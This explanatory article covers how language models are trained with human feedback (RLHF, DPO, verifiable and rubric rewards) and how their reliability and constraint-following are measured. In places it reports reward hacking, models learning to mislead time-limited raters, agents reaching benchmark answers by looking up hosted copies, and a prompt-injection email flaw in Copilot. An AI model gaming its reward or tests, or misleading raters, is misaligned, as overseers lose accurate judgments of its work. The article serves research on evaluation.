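# Robustness and trustworthiness of AI models trained with human feedback on hard tasks

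## What is training with human feedback, and what makes a task hard?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to raise a score based on people's judgments of its outputs. Developers use it because there is no formula for much of what people want from a model, such as a clear explanation or a fair summary. A person can still read two summaries and pick the better one, and RLHF turns thousands of such choices into a training signal. On hard tasks, people sometimes cannot tell good work from bad, at least in the time they have, and training may then reward work that only looks right. Researchers therefore ask how far to trust models trained this way, particularly in unusual cases that the training never covered.

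### From raw text to InstructGPT

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. A pretrained model can continue almost any passage, but it may continue a request instead of carrying it out. For example, when OpenAI researchers asked their model GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece, it produced a list of further story prompts.

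The frog example comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues turned GPT-3 into a model called InstructGPT, using a pipeline that later became standard. They hired about 40 contractors, who began by writing good answers to prompts. The researchers then trained GPT-3 to imitate these demonstrations, using about 13,000 prompts, a step called supervised fine-tuning.

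Imitation has limits. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, and that qualities such as tone have no single correct answer to copy. So the InstructGPT contractors also ranked outputs, four to nine for each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four outputs yields six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine yields 36.

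These comparisons train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an output and returns a number. The usual link between its numbers and people's choices is the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the output that the person chose, $y_l$ the one the person passed over, and $r(x,y)$ the reward model's score for output $y$. The left side is the predicted probability that a person picks $y_w$ over $y_l$. The function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. Fitting the reward model means choosing $r$ to make this loss small:

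$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

$D$ is the set of comparisons, $\mathbb{E}$ an average over it, and $\log$ the natural logarithm.

Liu and colleagues use a comparison from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback. Someone asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma"; another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change. The person preferred the Ramaphosa answer. Suppose a reward model gives that answer 1.5 and the Zuma answer 0.3 (the scores are invented for illustration). The difference is 1.2, so the reward model predicts a $1/(1+e^{-1.2})$, or about 77%, chance that the person prefers the Ramaphosa answer. The loss on this example is $-\log 0.77$, or 0.26. If the person had preferred the Zuma answer, the loss would have been 1.46, and training would have changed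 the scores much more.

Only the difference between the two scores enters the formula, so adding ten to both would change nothing. A reward score therefore has meaning only relative to the scores of other answers to the same prompt. If both answers are wrong, a reward model can predict perfectly which one people will prefer and still provide no information about whether either is correct.

In the last step the model that is being trained, now called the policy, produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The objective includes a penalty for drifting away from the starting point:

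$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

$\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives output $y$ to prompt $x$, $\rho$ is the distribution of prompts, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally the model produced by supervised fine-tuning. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x))$ over the policy's own outputs. $\beta$ sets how strongly drift from the reference model is penalized. If an output has probability 0.001 under the reference model and 0.1 under the policy, the log ratio is $\log 100$, about 4.6, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the output needs 0.46 extra points of reward to offset the penalty. The penalty is needed because the reward model was trained on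 only certain kinds of output. Its scores for very different outputs are guesses, and a policy can raise them without improving (reward hacking).

InstructGPT was a clear success by its developers' chosen measure, human preference. Contractors preferred its outputs to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 85% of the time, and they preferred even a version with 1.3 billion parameters. But their judgments were noisy. Two contractors agreed on which output was better about 73% of the time, and to save money, the developers collected only one judgment for most comparisons.

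Ouyang and colleagues also noted that InstructGPT performed worse on instructions with "multiple explicit constraints", such as a request for ten films made in the 1930s and set in France, than on simpler requests. They based this observation on their experience of using the model and did not measure the size of the drop. InstructGPT still followed explicit constraints more often than GPT-3 did.

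### What has changed since 2022

One change removed machinery. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the fact that the penalised objective above has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities for prompt $x$ add up to one. The exponential deserves attention. If the two answers about South Africa start out equally likely, a reward gap of 1.2 makes the better-scored one about 3.3 times as likely when $\beta = 1$, and roughly 160,000 times as likely when $\beta = 0.1$. With a weak penalty, a modest mistake in the reward becomes a near-certainty in behaviour.

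The trick in direct preference optimisation (DPO) is to solve this equation for $r$ and put the result into the Bradley–Terry loss. $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers, so it cancels, and what remains involves only the policy and the reference model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

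Developers can train on the comparisons directly, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning loop. In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that this matched or beat the older method on summarisation and short dialogue. But it still uses the same human choices, including any mistakes in them.

A larger change was to replace human scoring with a program wherever possible. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program compares a mathematical answer with a known solution or runs code against tests. In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026) trace the method to the Tülu 3 project and credit DeepSeek-R1 with making it popular. Results obtained with such checks alone are evidence about optimisation against a test, and only indirectly about training with human judgment.

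A rubric falls between those two. It is a list of criteria for one task that an output either meets or does not. Experts write the list, and a grader, usually another language model, applies it to every output during training. Mehta and colleagues, who work at the data company Surge AI, ask rubric writers to restate what the user wants before writing any criteria. In their example, a user asks for help improving their Spanish while fluently summarising an economics article in that language. Criteria based on the literal request would reward vocabulary lists for beginners. Mehta and colleagues also test the grader. They mark a reference answer by hand and check that the grader gives the same verdict, then edit the answer so that the correct verdict changes and check whether the grader's verdict changes too. One criterion, that a poem should avoid alliteration, failed because the grader counted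 the phrase "his heart" as alliteration.

Papers use these names inconsistently. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists rubric rewards as a separate category beside RLHF and RLVR, while Mehta and colleagues call their own rubric training RLVR. The source of the judgment matters more for reliability than the name. An expert-written rubric is human feedback given in advance and in general terms, which a model then interprets. According to *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), such rewards "remain proxy objectives".

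Current training mixes these sources because their weaknesses differ. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) explains that reward models fitted to preferences apply to almost any task but are opaque, while automatic checks are reliable but work only when a program can check the outcome. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, describes a study in which combining verifiable rewards for closed problems with rubric rewards for open questions worked better than using either alone.

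The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a mixture far from the 2022 method. The Chinese company DeepSeek uses rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, it has replaced the conventional reward model with the policy itself, which grades outputs using rubrics. The policy is trained to judge as well as to answer, with only a small set of human annotations. DeepSeek describes the resulting scores as highly robust, but a model grading outputs like its own may miss the kinds of mistakes it makes itself. Anthropic still uses crowd workers to help improve its models, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection" among their tasks.

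### Three senses of "hard"

People call a task hard for reasons that have little to do with one another, and human feedback copes with them very differently.

Some tasks are hard to do, such as finding a formal proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. In its own evaluation, DeepSeek allowed its model up to 500 tool calls on a problem of this kind, but a program decided whether the finished proof was valid. This kind of difficulty does not corrupt the reward. The main problem it causes is that a model that never succeeds has nothing to learn from.

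Other tasks are hard for a person to check. A multiple-choice question about a 5,000-token story may be easy for someone who has read the story carefully, but a rater with three minutes cannot read it all and has to rely on how convincing the answer sounds. Raters who lack expertise in a subject have the same problem. Ouyang and colleagues generally told their contractors to skip outputs they lacked the knowledge to judge, which keeps uninformed judgments out of the data but presumably leaves specialist subjects with less feedback.

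Some tasks are hard because they have many constraints, meaning requirements that can each be checked separately. A film lover could check each entry in a list of 1930s films set in France within a minute, but getting everything right at once is difficult. The prompts Mehta and colleagues wrote have between 10 and 40 criteria, with a median of 19. Some requirements depend on others, some apply only under certain conditions, some need planning ahead and some go unstated. For example, a staff rota might require that nobody works two nights running, that the new employee always shares a shift with a supervisor, and that the Thursday shift ends early if Friday is a holiday. Moving one person to satisfy one rule can break another. A rater who glances at two rotas may well choose the neater one without noticing the broken rule, which is a good reason to use a rubric.

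A drug plan for an elderly patient with heart failure, epilepsy and failing kidneys is hard in all three ways. Few doctors could write a good one unaided. The plan has to account for drug interactions, dose limits, the patient's budget and perhaps a wish to avoid injections. A lay rater, or a doctor in a hurry, could approve a version with a dangerous dose, and the harm might take months to appear. A specialist's rubric would help, especially if each factual criterion included the correct answer for the grader to compare against, as Mehta and colleagues advise, but the specialist can only include the answer if they already know it.

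### Correctness, approval and the proxy reward

When a task is hard to check, a word like "quality" is too vague to describe an output. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between whether an output is correct, whether a person approves it, and what score it receives in training. The training score is called the proxy reward because it stands in for what the developers want. The paper's experiments illustrate each of these ideas with one reading task and one programming task.

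| | Questions about a long text | Programming problems |
|---|---|---|
| True correctness | The answer matches the verdict of three to five people who had no time limit | The program passes every test, 34 on average |
| Human approval | A reader with three minutes rates the answer as more likely right than wrong | A student with ten minutes, who may run the code, does the same |
| Proxy reward | The score of a reward model fitted to earlier human judgments | The program passes the two simplest tests |

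Even the top row is only the best verdict available, or gold label: a program can pass 34 tests and fail a thirty-fifth.

Wen and colleagues had too few human ratings to train a reward model for the programming task. Instead, they observed that their evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, and built a reward that imitated this. The reward correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Two humans' verdicts correlated with each other at 0.63, while true correctness correlated with human verdicts at only 0.49. The reward therefore predicted the evaluators' approval fairly well, and better than correctness did. It did so partly because it was designed to imitate them, and the evaluators were ten students. Still, the results show how much room there can be for an output to win approval for reasons other than correctness.

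Closing the gap between proxy and approval requires different methods from closing the gap between approval and correctness. More comparisons or a larger reward model can bring the proxy closer to what people approve. They don't stop raters from approving wrong answers, and may make the problem worse, because a better reward model reproduces the raters' errors more faithfully. InstructGPT showed a mild form of this problem. When asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this was partly because they had told raters to reward humility about uncertain matters. They thought that raters tended to favour hedged answers and that the reward model learned this preference.

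To study the gap between approval and correctness, someone has to know the right answer when the raters do not. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed experiments that meet this requirement. Cotra wanted researchers to choose tasks with no simple automatic score, such as giving health advice, where an existing model might already be able to outperform the people training it. The researchers would then look for ways those people could still get the model's best work. GPT-3, for example, had learned a lot about illness, but by default it tended to write like a random internet user.

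Cotra suggested a design called "sandwiching", in which the model is more capable at a task than one group of people and less capable than another. For example, people who cannot program might train a coding model, using whatever tools and assistance the researchers can devise, with the goal of matching a version that software engineers trained. The engineers' judgments must stay out of the non-programmers' training, or the comparison is invalid. The design also requires a task that some people still do better than the model. A time limit can create a similar arrangement more easily. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, readers with a time limit serve as the weaker group, and people who read the same texts without one supply the answers.

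## How can robustness and trustworthiness be measured?

Anyone with a gold label for every output can measure how often a model is right. But people who depend on a model usually also want it to succeed repeatedly on the same task, cope with the same request in different words, give some warning when it is likely to be wrong, and do little damage when it fails. Each of these properties can be measured, and two models with the same average accuracy can score very differently on them.

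### Two models with the same accuracy

Suppose two models each succeed in 90% of their runs on a set of 1,000 tasks. The erratic model has a 90% chance of solving any task on each run. The steady model always solves the same 900 tasks and always fails the other 100. If each model runs every task four times, it will fail about 400 of its 4,000 runs. The erratic model's failures will be spread over about 344 tasks, while the steady model's will all be on the same 100.

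Two measures show the difference. pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all $k$ succeed. If $p_t$ is the chance of success on task $t$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_t\big[1-(1-p_t)^k\big], \qquad \text{pass\^{}}k = \mathbb{E}_t\big[p_t^{\,k}\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}_t$ is an average over tasks.

| | Erratic model | Steady model |
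|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| pass@4 | 0.9999 | 0.90 |
| pass^4 | 0.656 | 0.90 |
| Outcome consistency (defined below) | 0.64 | 1 |

The steady model is easier to rely on for unattended work. An airline could use testing to identify the 100 tasks the model always fails and send them to staff, and the model would never fail on the rest. The erratic model's failures change from one attempt to the next, so no such list exists for it. It has an advantage when mistakes do no harm and someone can recognise a right answer, because a second or third attempt nearly always succeeds. Even without a checker, taking the majority of three yes-or-no answers would raise its accuracy from 90% to 97%. Repetition doesn't improve the steady model's accuracy, and anyone who takes five identical answers as a sign of correctness will be wrong about all 100 tasks it fails.

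pass@k therefore describes what a model can do when something reliable picks out the successes. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, measured how much that matters. Their best model wrote at least one correct program within 100 attempts for 77.5% of 164 programming problems. When they chose one of the 100 programs by the model's own average token probability, without looking at test results, only 44.5% of the choices were correct. On a task that people cannot check, nobody can do the picking, and a high pass@k is of little use.

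Nobody knows $p_t$ exactly, so researchers estimate both quantities from recorded runs. If a task has $n$ runs, of which $c$ succeed, the standard estimates are

$$\text{pass@}k \approx 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}, \qquad \text{pass\^{}}k \approx \binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

averaged over tasks. The fraction on the right is the share of all possible groups of $k$ runs that contain only successes. With ten runs and nine successes there are 210 groups of four, and 126 of them avoid the failure, so the estimate of pass^4 is 0.6. All 210 contain a success, so the estimate of pass@4 is 1.

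Substituting the observed success rate for $p$ in $p^k$ gives a biased estimate of pass^k. Chen and colleagues warn of the same problem with the equivalent shortcut for pass@k. If a task succeeds half the time, its true pass^2 is 0.25. Two runs give an observed rate of 0, 0.5 or 1 with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, and the squares of these rates average 0.375. The counting formula gives 1 when both runs succeed and 0 otherwise, so it averages to the correct value of 0.25.

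pass^k comes from a test of customer service. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, had models work for an imaginary shop and airline as agents, meaning that they act through software tools. A second language model plays the customer. The agent has to follow a written policy, and a run succeeds if the database ends in the one correct state and the replies contain the required facts. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, completed about 61% of the shop's tasks in a single run, but its pass^8 was only about 25%. If every task had had the same 61% chance, pass^8 would have been 2%, and if all the failures had been fixed ones it would have stayed at 61%. GPT-4o evidently had both kinds.

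The two kinds of failure may also need different remedies. Toloka's *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* reports that new model versions and higher reasoning settings repair many random failures but few consistent ones. Between 93% and 99% of the tasks that a model always failed remained unsolved after an upgrade. Toloka is a vendor reporting its own tests, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that the steady model's 100 tasks might stay unsolved for a long time.

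### Four dimensions of reliability

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) at Princeton University made the most complete attempt to quantify reliability. They looked at how engineers certify aircraft, nuclear plants and cars, and found four recurring concerns: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They divide these into twelve measures, each scored from 0 to 1, where 1 is best.

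Consistency is sameness across repeated runs. Its main measure, outcome consistency, is

$$C_{\text{out}} = \mathbb{E}_t\big[(2\hat p_t-1)^2\big]$$

where $\hat p_t$ is the observed success rate on task $t$. The variance of a pass-or-fail result is $\hat p_t(1-\hat p_t)$, which can be at most 0.25. Dividing by 0.25 and subtracting from 1 gives $(2\hat p_t-1)^2$. A task that always succeeds scores 1, and so does a task that always fails. An even split scores 0. The other consistency measures compare the kinds of action an agent takes, the order in which it takes them, and the time and money it uses.

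Robustness is the share of accuracy that survives a change in conditions. For rephrased prompts,

$$R_{\text{prompt}} = \min\!\left(\frac{\text{accuracy on rephrased prompts}}{\text{accuracy on original prompts}},\,1\right)$$

One way to measure robustness is to divide a model's success rate on rephrased tasks by its success rate on the original tasks. A model that falls from 80% to 68% scores 0.85. Because the ratio compares averages, gains on some tasks can offset losses on others. A model that solved 80 of 100 tasks in both versions would score 1 even if rephrasing made it fail ten tasks it had solved and solve ten it had failed. The same ratio can measure robustness to tool faults and changes in data formats.

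Predictability concerns the confidence a model states. Calibration error sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence and compares each bin's average confidence $\bar c_b$ with the share of its answers that are right, $\bar y_b$:

$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\bar y_b-\bar c_b\big|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$ and $N$ is the total. The Brier score is the average of $(c_i-y_i)^2$ over individual answers, where $c_i$ is the stated confidence and $y_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Rabanser and colleagues subtract both measures from 1, so that higher is better, and use the resulting Brier value as the score for the whole dimension.

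The steady model shows why both measures are useful. If it states 90% confidence on every task, its calibration error is zero, but nobody can tell from its confidence which 100 tasks it will fail. Its Brier score is $0.9\times0.01+0.1\times0.81=0.09$. If it stated 100% on the tasks it solves and 0% on the others, its calibration error would still be zero, and its Brier score would fall to zero. Another measure, discrimination, captures only how well confidence separates successes from failures. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success has higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure.

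Safety has a narrow meaning here: how often an agent breaks a rule, and how badly.

$$S = 1-P(\text{violation})\times\mathbb{E}[\text{severity}\mid\text{violation}]$$

A low-severity violation counts 0.25, a medium one 0.5 and a high one 1. According to Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku* page, that early-2024 model broke a rule in 64% of its runs on the airline tasks, with an average severity of 0.70, so its safety score was 0.55. GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, broke a rule in only 5% of runs and scored 0.97, according to Princeton's *GPT-5.2* page. Its violations were much rarer but only slightly milder, with an average severity of 0.63.

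The overall reliability score is the plain average of consistency, predictability and robustness. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because the worst harms are rare and would barely affect an average. An agent that behaved well in 99% of runs and caused a catastrophe in the other 1% would have a safety score of 0.99. If safety counted for a quarter of the overall score, those catastrophes would lower the total by only 0.0025. They therefore report safety separately and treat any decline in it as a failure to meet a hard requirement. The safety score has a milder form of the same weakness because it multiplies frequency by severity. Catastrophes in 1% of runs and trivial slips in 4% give the same 0.99, so frequency and severity are best read separately.

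### What the Princeton study found

Rabanser and colleagues measured 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. The first was GAIA's validation set, 165 questions with short, definite answers that take web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning to find. The second was 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks. They left out the rest because other researchers had found errors in them. According to Princeton's *Benchmark* page for τ-bench, some answer keys contradicted the airline's policy, and some tasks asked for flights on dates already past. Programs check success on both benchmarks, so accuracy here means correctness and does not depend on human approval.

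The protocol called for five runs of each task, with the randomness setting at zero where a model allowed it. GPT-4o wrote five versions of each task in the style of a hurried user, such as "need the population of the capital city where eiffel tower is". Tool calls ran into simulated timeouts, server errors and other faults 20% of the time. The researchers also renamed data fields and changed formats, for example from 14:00 to 2:00 PM. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o checked the records for broken rules.

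Accuracy rose much more than reliability. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the 15 agents' average accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, while their overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. The table compares the oldest model with GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026. Its data come from Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 and *Benchmark* page for GAIA.

| | GAIA: Claude 3 Haiku | GAIA: GPT-5.5 | τ-bench: Claude 3 Haiku | τ-bench: GPT-5.5 |
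|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 12.9% | 62.8% | 20.5% | 79.5% |
| Consistency | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Predictability | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.84 |
| Robustness | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.89 |
| Safety (reported separately) | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.96 |

Consistency improved least across the 15 models. Agents often failed on tasks they had solved in another run, and smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to approach a task. Every agent on GAIA varied less in the kinds of action it took than in their order. Token use and cost also varied widely between runs of the same task.

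Tool faults and format changes did little harm. On GAIA, 14 of the 15 agents kept at least 95% of their accuracy when tools failed, and all kept at least 91% when formats changed. Rephrasing did more harm, with scores from 0.66 to 1.00. But the fault test may have been too easy, because in the published pseudocode the testing software retries a failed call up to three times, with success chances of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. If the actual code does the same, agents have to handle an error on only about 2% of all calls.

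Newer models' stated confidence was closer to their actual success rates, especially for Anthropic's models. Discrimination, or how well confidence separates successes from failures, improved on τ-bench but stagnated or worsened on GAIA. A model could therefore estimate its overall success rate well even if its confidence on individual tasks was a poor indicator of failure. Newer models also broke fewer rules, though wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

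### How strong is the finding?

Part of the gap between accuracy and reliability arises because accuracy limits how much a model's outcomes can vary. A model that fails nearly every task is almost automatically consistent, while one that succeeds about half the time has the most room to vary. On GAIA, Claude 3 Haiku's accuracy was 12.9%, so its outcome consistency could not fall below 0.55, whatever the mix of tasks. GPT-5.5's accuracy was 62.8%, so its consistency could fall to 0.07. Claude 3 Haiku scored 0.84 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.60, but these become 0.64 and 0.57 when each score is measured as a share of the distance from its lowest possible value to 1. These figures support the claim that consistency has hardly improved on open-ended tasks, but they are poor evidence that it has got worse.

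The small number of runs also matters. A task that an agent completes half the time should score 0 on outcome consistency, but over five runs it will score 0.2 on average, because the share of successes varies by chance. The τ-bench results may rest on even fewer runs. Accuracies of 20.5%, 60.3% and 79.5% correspond to 16, 47 and 62 successes in 78 runs, which would be three runs of each of the 26 tasks. If so, GPT-5.2's average severity comes from four violations. A test of this size provides very little evidence about rare harms, and bounding them requires other methods and many more runs.

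The published figures have also changed. An error in the original formula for outcome consistency, spotted by four outside readers, gave a score of zero to every task whose runs did not all have the same outcome. In *New Paper*, a post about the preprint, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan had reported outcome consistency between 30% and 75%. The corrected scores are generally higher. The final version also closes three routes to GAIA's answers. The correct answer was in a file that the agent could open, file paths revealed the benchmark's name, and some agents went straight to websites that host copies of the answers. According to Princeton, the main trend holds after these corrections. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable on GAIA.

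Those two models and Gemini 3.5 Flash were still among the newest on the tracker in late November 2026, so its scores don't directly measure models from the second half of the year. A vendor study, Toloka's *GPT-5.6 got smarter then it kept acting*, covers slightly later models. GPT-5.6 models scored 4 to 9 points lower than GPT-5.5 on Toloka's own workflows, although they led on most public tests. In two-thirds of the regressions Toloka reviewed, the agent wrote a wrong value or took extra actions, such as opening a second support ticket for the same problem. If this holds elsewhere, a more capable model can still be a less dependable replacement for the old one.

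Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan give three reasons they might be wrong. First, their choice of measures is partly subjective, though they fixed the list before running the experiments. Second, reliability might stop mattering once accuracy is high enough. They reply that high-stakes autonomous work would require 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before this happened, and they doubt that agents based on language models are heading there. Third, reliability may be improving quickly, even if more slowly than accuracy. Extending their results in a straight line gives perfect reliability in about three years, but they expect going from 90% to 99% to be about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%.

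In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) add recoverability and governability to the framework's four dimensions. They also insist that anyone claiming a system is reliable must define failure, state the conditions in which the claim holds, and provide evidence from the exact system in use. Changing a prompt, a tool or the model can invalidate the old evidence. Rabanser and colleagues agree that traditional reliability engineering needs all this, but argue that nobody can yet specify it for agents that face arbitrary requests and websites. The demand seems reasonable for a company with one defined use, since it can at least write down which requests it expects and what would count as a failure.

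Pan and colleagues also count a correct answer as a failure if the reasoning behind it is invalid. They consider it reliable behaviour for a system to notice that its reasoning lacks support and hand the case to a person. The benchmarks in the Princeton study, by contrast, mainly measure results. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can pass a τ-bench task after issuing a refund that the customer never confirmed.

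None of this isolates the effect of human feedback. The Princeton study compares finished models and does not vary their training. Rabanser and colleagues suspect that developers have deliberately worked on calibration and safety, which would explain why those improved most, but companies disclose too little about their training for anyone to confirm this.

### The broader meaning of trustworthiness

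Rabanser and colleagues avoid the word "trustworthiness" because in AI research it covers much more than dependable operation. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes safety, robustness, privacy, system security, value alignment, transparency, fairness and accountability under the term. DecodingTrust and TrustLLM, two sets of tests for language models, also use the broad sense, which includes truthfulness, bias, privacy, toxicity and ethics.

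The engineering measures can miss all of these. A model that screened loan applications could reject qualified people from one neighbourhood every time, however the application was worded. It would still look accurate and dependable if its answers were checked against the bank's own biased decisions. The Princeton tests also include only accidental faults and innocent rephrasings. Qi and colleagues describe a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, since fixed, that let an attacker's email trigger a leak of sensitive data without the user clicking anything. An assistant could pass every test of timeouts and renamed fields and still have a weakness like that.

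The formulas for outcome consistency, robustness and predictability all require a judgment of whether each run succeeded. On hard-to-check tasks, that judgment may reflect what people approved instead of what was correct. A model that misled its raters every time would then count as accurate and perfectly consistent, and its high confidence would count as good calibration. Gold labels are therefore at least as important for measuring reliability as for measuring accuracy.

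The broad tests have a different weakness when they report a single average for each property. An average rate of toxic or biased answers does not show whether the same prompts fail every time or whether any prompt might fail occasionally. A combined score also does not show what a developer gave up to improve it. Qi and colleagues point out that more memory can make an agent more useful but increase the risk to privacy, and that safeguards against disaster can make it less useful.

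Repeated runs can fill part of this gap, because pass^k works for any property that a test can mark as pass or fail. Suppose a model keeps a customer's address private in 99% of conversations with people trying to extract it. If the conversations are independent, the chance that it keeps the address private in all of 100 conversations is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%.

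## How often do models satisfy every constraint of a demanding request?

A request with many constraints is a severe test for the same reason that pass^k is: a single failure spoils the result. If a model meets each of $n$ constraints with probability $p$, and the outcomes are independent, then

$$P(\text{all met}) = p^n$$

| Chance of meeting each constraint | 3 constraints | 10 | 21 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
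| 90% | 73% | 35% | 11% | 1% |
| 96% | 88% | 66% | 42% | 20% |
| 99% | 97% | 90% | 81% | 67% |
| 99.8% | 99% | 98% | 96% | 92% |

ComplexConstraints, a benchmark by Mehta and colleagues, has about 21 criteria per task. In June 2026 the best model met every criterion on about 40% of the tasks. If each criterion has the same independent probability $p$ of being met, then $p^{21}=0.40$ and $p$ is about 96%, so a model can follow nearly every instruction and still fail most requests. To pass 95% of such tasks, it would have to meet about 99.8% of the criteria.

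A single missed requirement matters more in some tasks than in others. Someone can fix a stray heading in an email in seconds, but only after checking all 21 requirements to find it.

### Why constraints do not fail independently

The 96% figure assumes independence. Without that assumption, a 40% task pass rate could mean a criterion pass rate anywhere from 40% (if every failed answer breaks every criterion) to 97% (if every failed answer breaks exactly one).

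Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexIF*, tested 14 models released before the summer of 2026. On 236 tasks with 10 to 14 criteria each, Gemini 3.1 Pro met 90.3% of the criteria. If its failures were independent, it would have met every criterion on about 31% of the tasks, but it did so on 48%. Qwen3 32B, a much weaker model, met 84.6% of the criteria and passed 36% of the tasks, compared with about 15% expected under independence. A model that fails one criterion of a task is more likely to fail others in the same task, so its failures are concentrated in fewer tasks. Xu and colleagues suggest that some tasks make all their criteria hard to meet.

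The constraints in a request can also depend on each other. Surge AI gives the example of an expense claim, in which the model has to convert the currency, apply a daily cap and enter the result in a quarterly report. A wrong exchange rate corrupts every later step, so one mistake can break several criteria. In a staff rota, meeting one rule can make another harder to meet, so a model could easily meet each rule on its own but rarely meet all of them together.

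Conditional constraints are also hard to measure because a test may never trigger them. A company might refund customers automatically when their balance is below a threshold, unless their fraud score is too high. If no customer in the test has a high fraud score, a model that ignores the exception still passes. Its pass rate is then weak evidence of how it would treat customers with high scores.

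The main difficulty with unstated constraints is noticing them. For example, the owner of an Indian restaurant who asks for a weekly schedule may not say that staff with religious objections to pork should not prepare it. A model that misses this may miss it on every attempt. Its chance of success is then close to 0 on that constraint and close to 1 on the rest, which an average doesn't show. If a model meets 20 constraints 99% of the time and a twenty-first only 40% of the time, its average is still about 96%, but it satisfies all 21 only 33% of the time. Most of its failures have a single cause that someone could look for.

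### From counting words to expert rubrics

Early tests used constraints that a program could check. IFEval, released in 2023, had 25 types of constraint, such as a minimum word count or a ban on commas. The checks are exact and easy to run, but they don't test whether the text makes sense. The word "blue" repeated 300 times would satisfy a request for a 300-word essay without commas. Mehta and colleagues also criticize such checks because nonsense can pass them. By 2026 leading models scored close to 100% on IFEval, so it could no longer distinguish between them.

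Two benchmarks from 2024 tested models on combinations of constraints. FollowBench added constraints to an instruction one at a time, and performance fell as they accumulated. ComplexBench combined them in structures such as chains, where each step builds on the previous one, and selections, where the instruction that applies depends on a condition. Both used a language model to judge requirements that a program could not check.

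IFBench, from the research institute Ai2, again uses automatic checks, with 58 new types of constraint. Models tuned to IFEval's rules did poorly on it, which suggests they had learned those rules rather than a general ability to follow instructions. When Ai2 reported on IFBench in 2026, Grok 4.20 had the top score, 82.9%.

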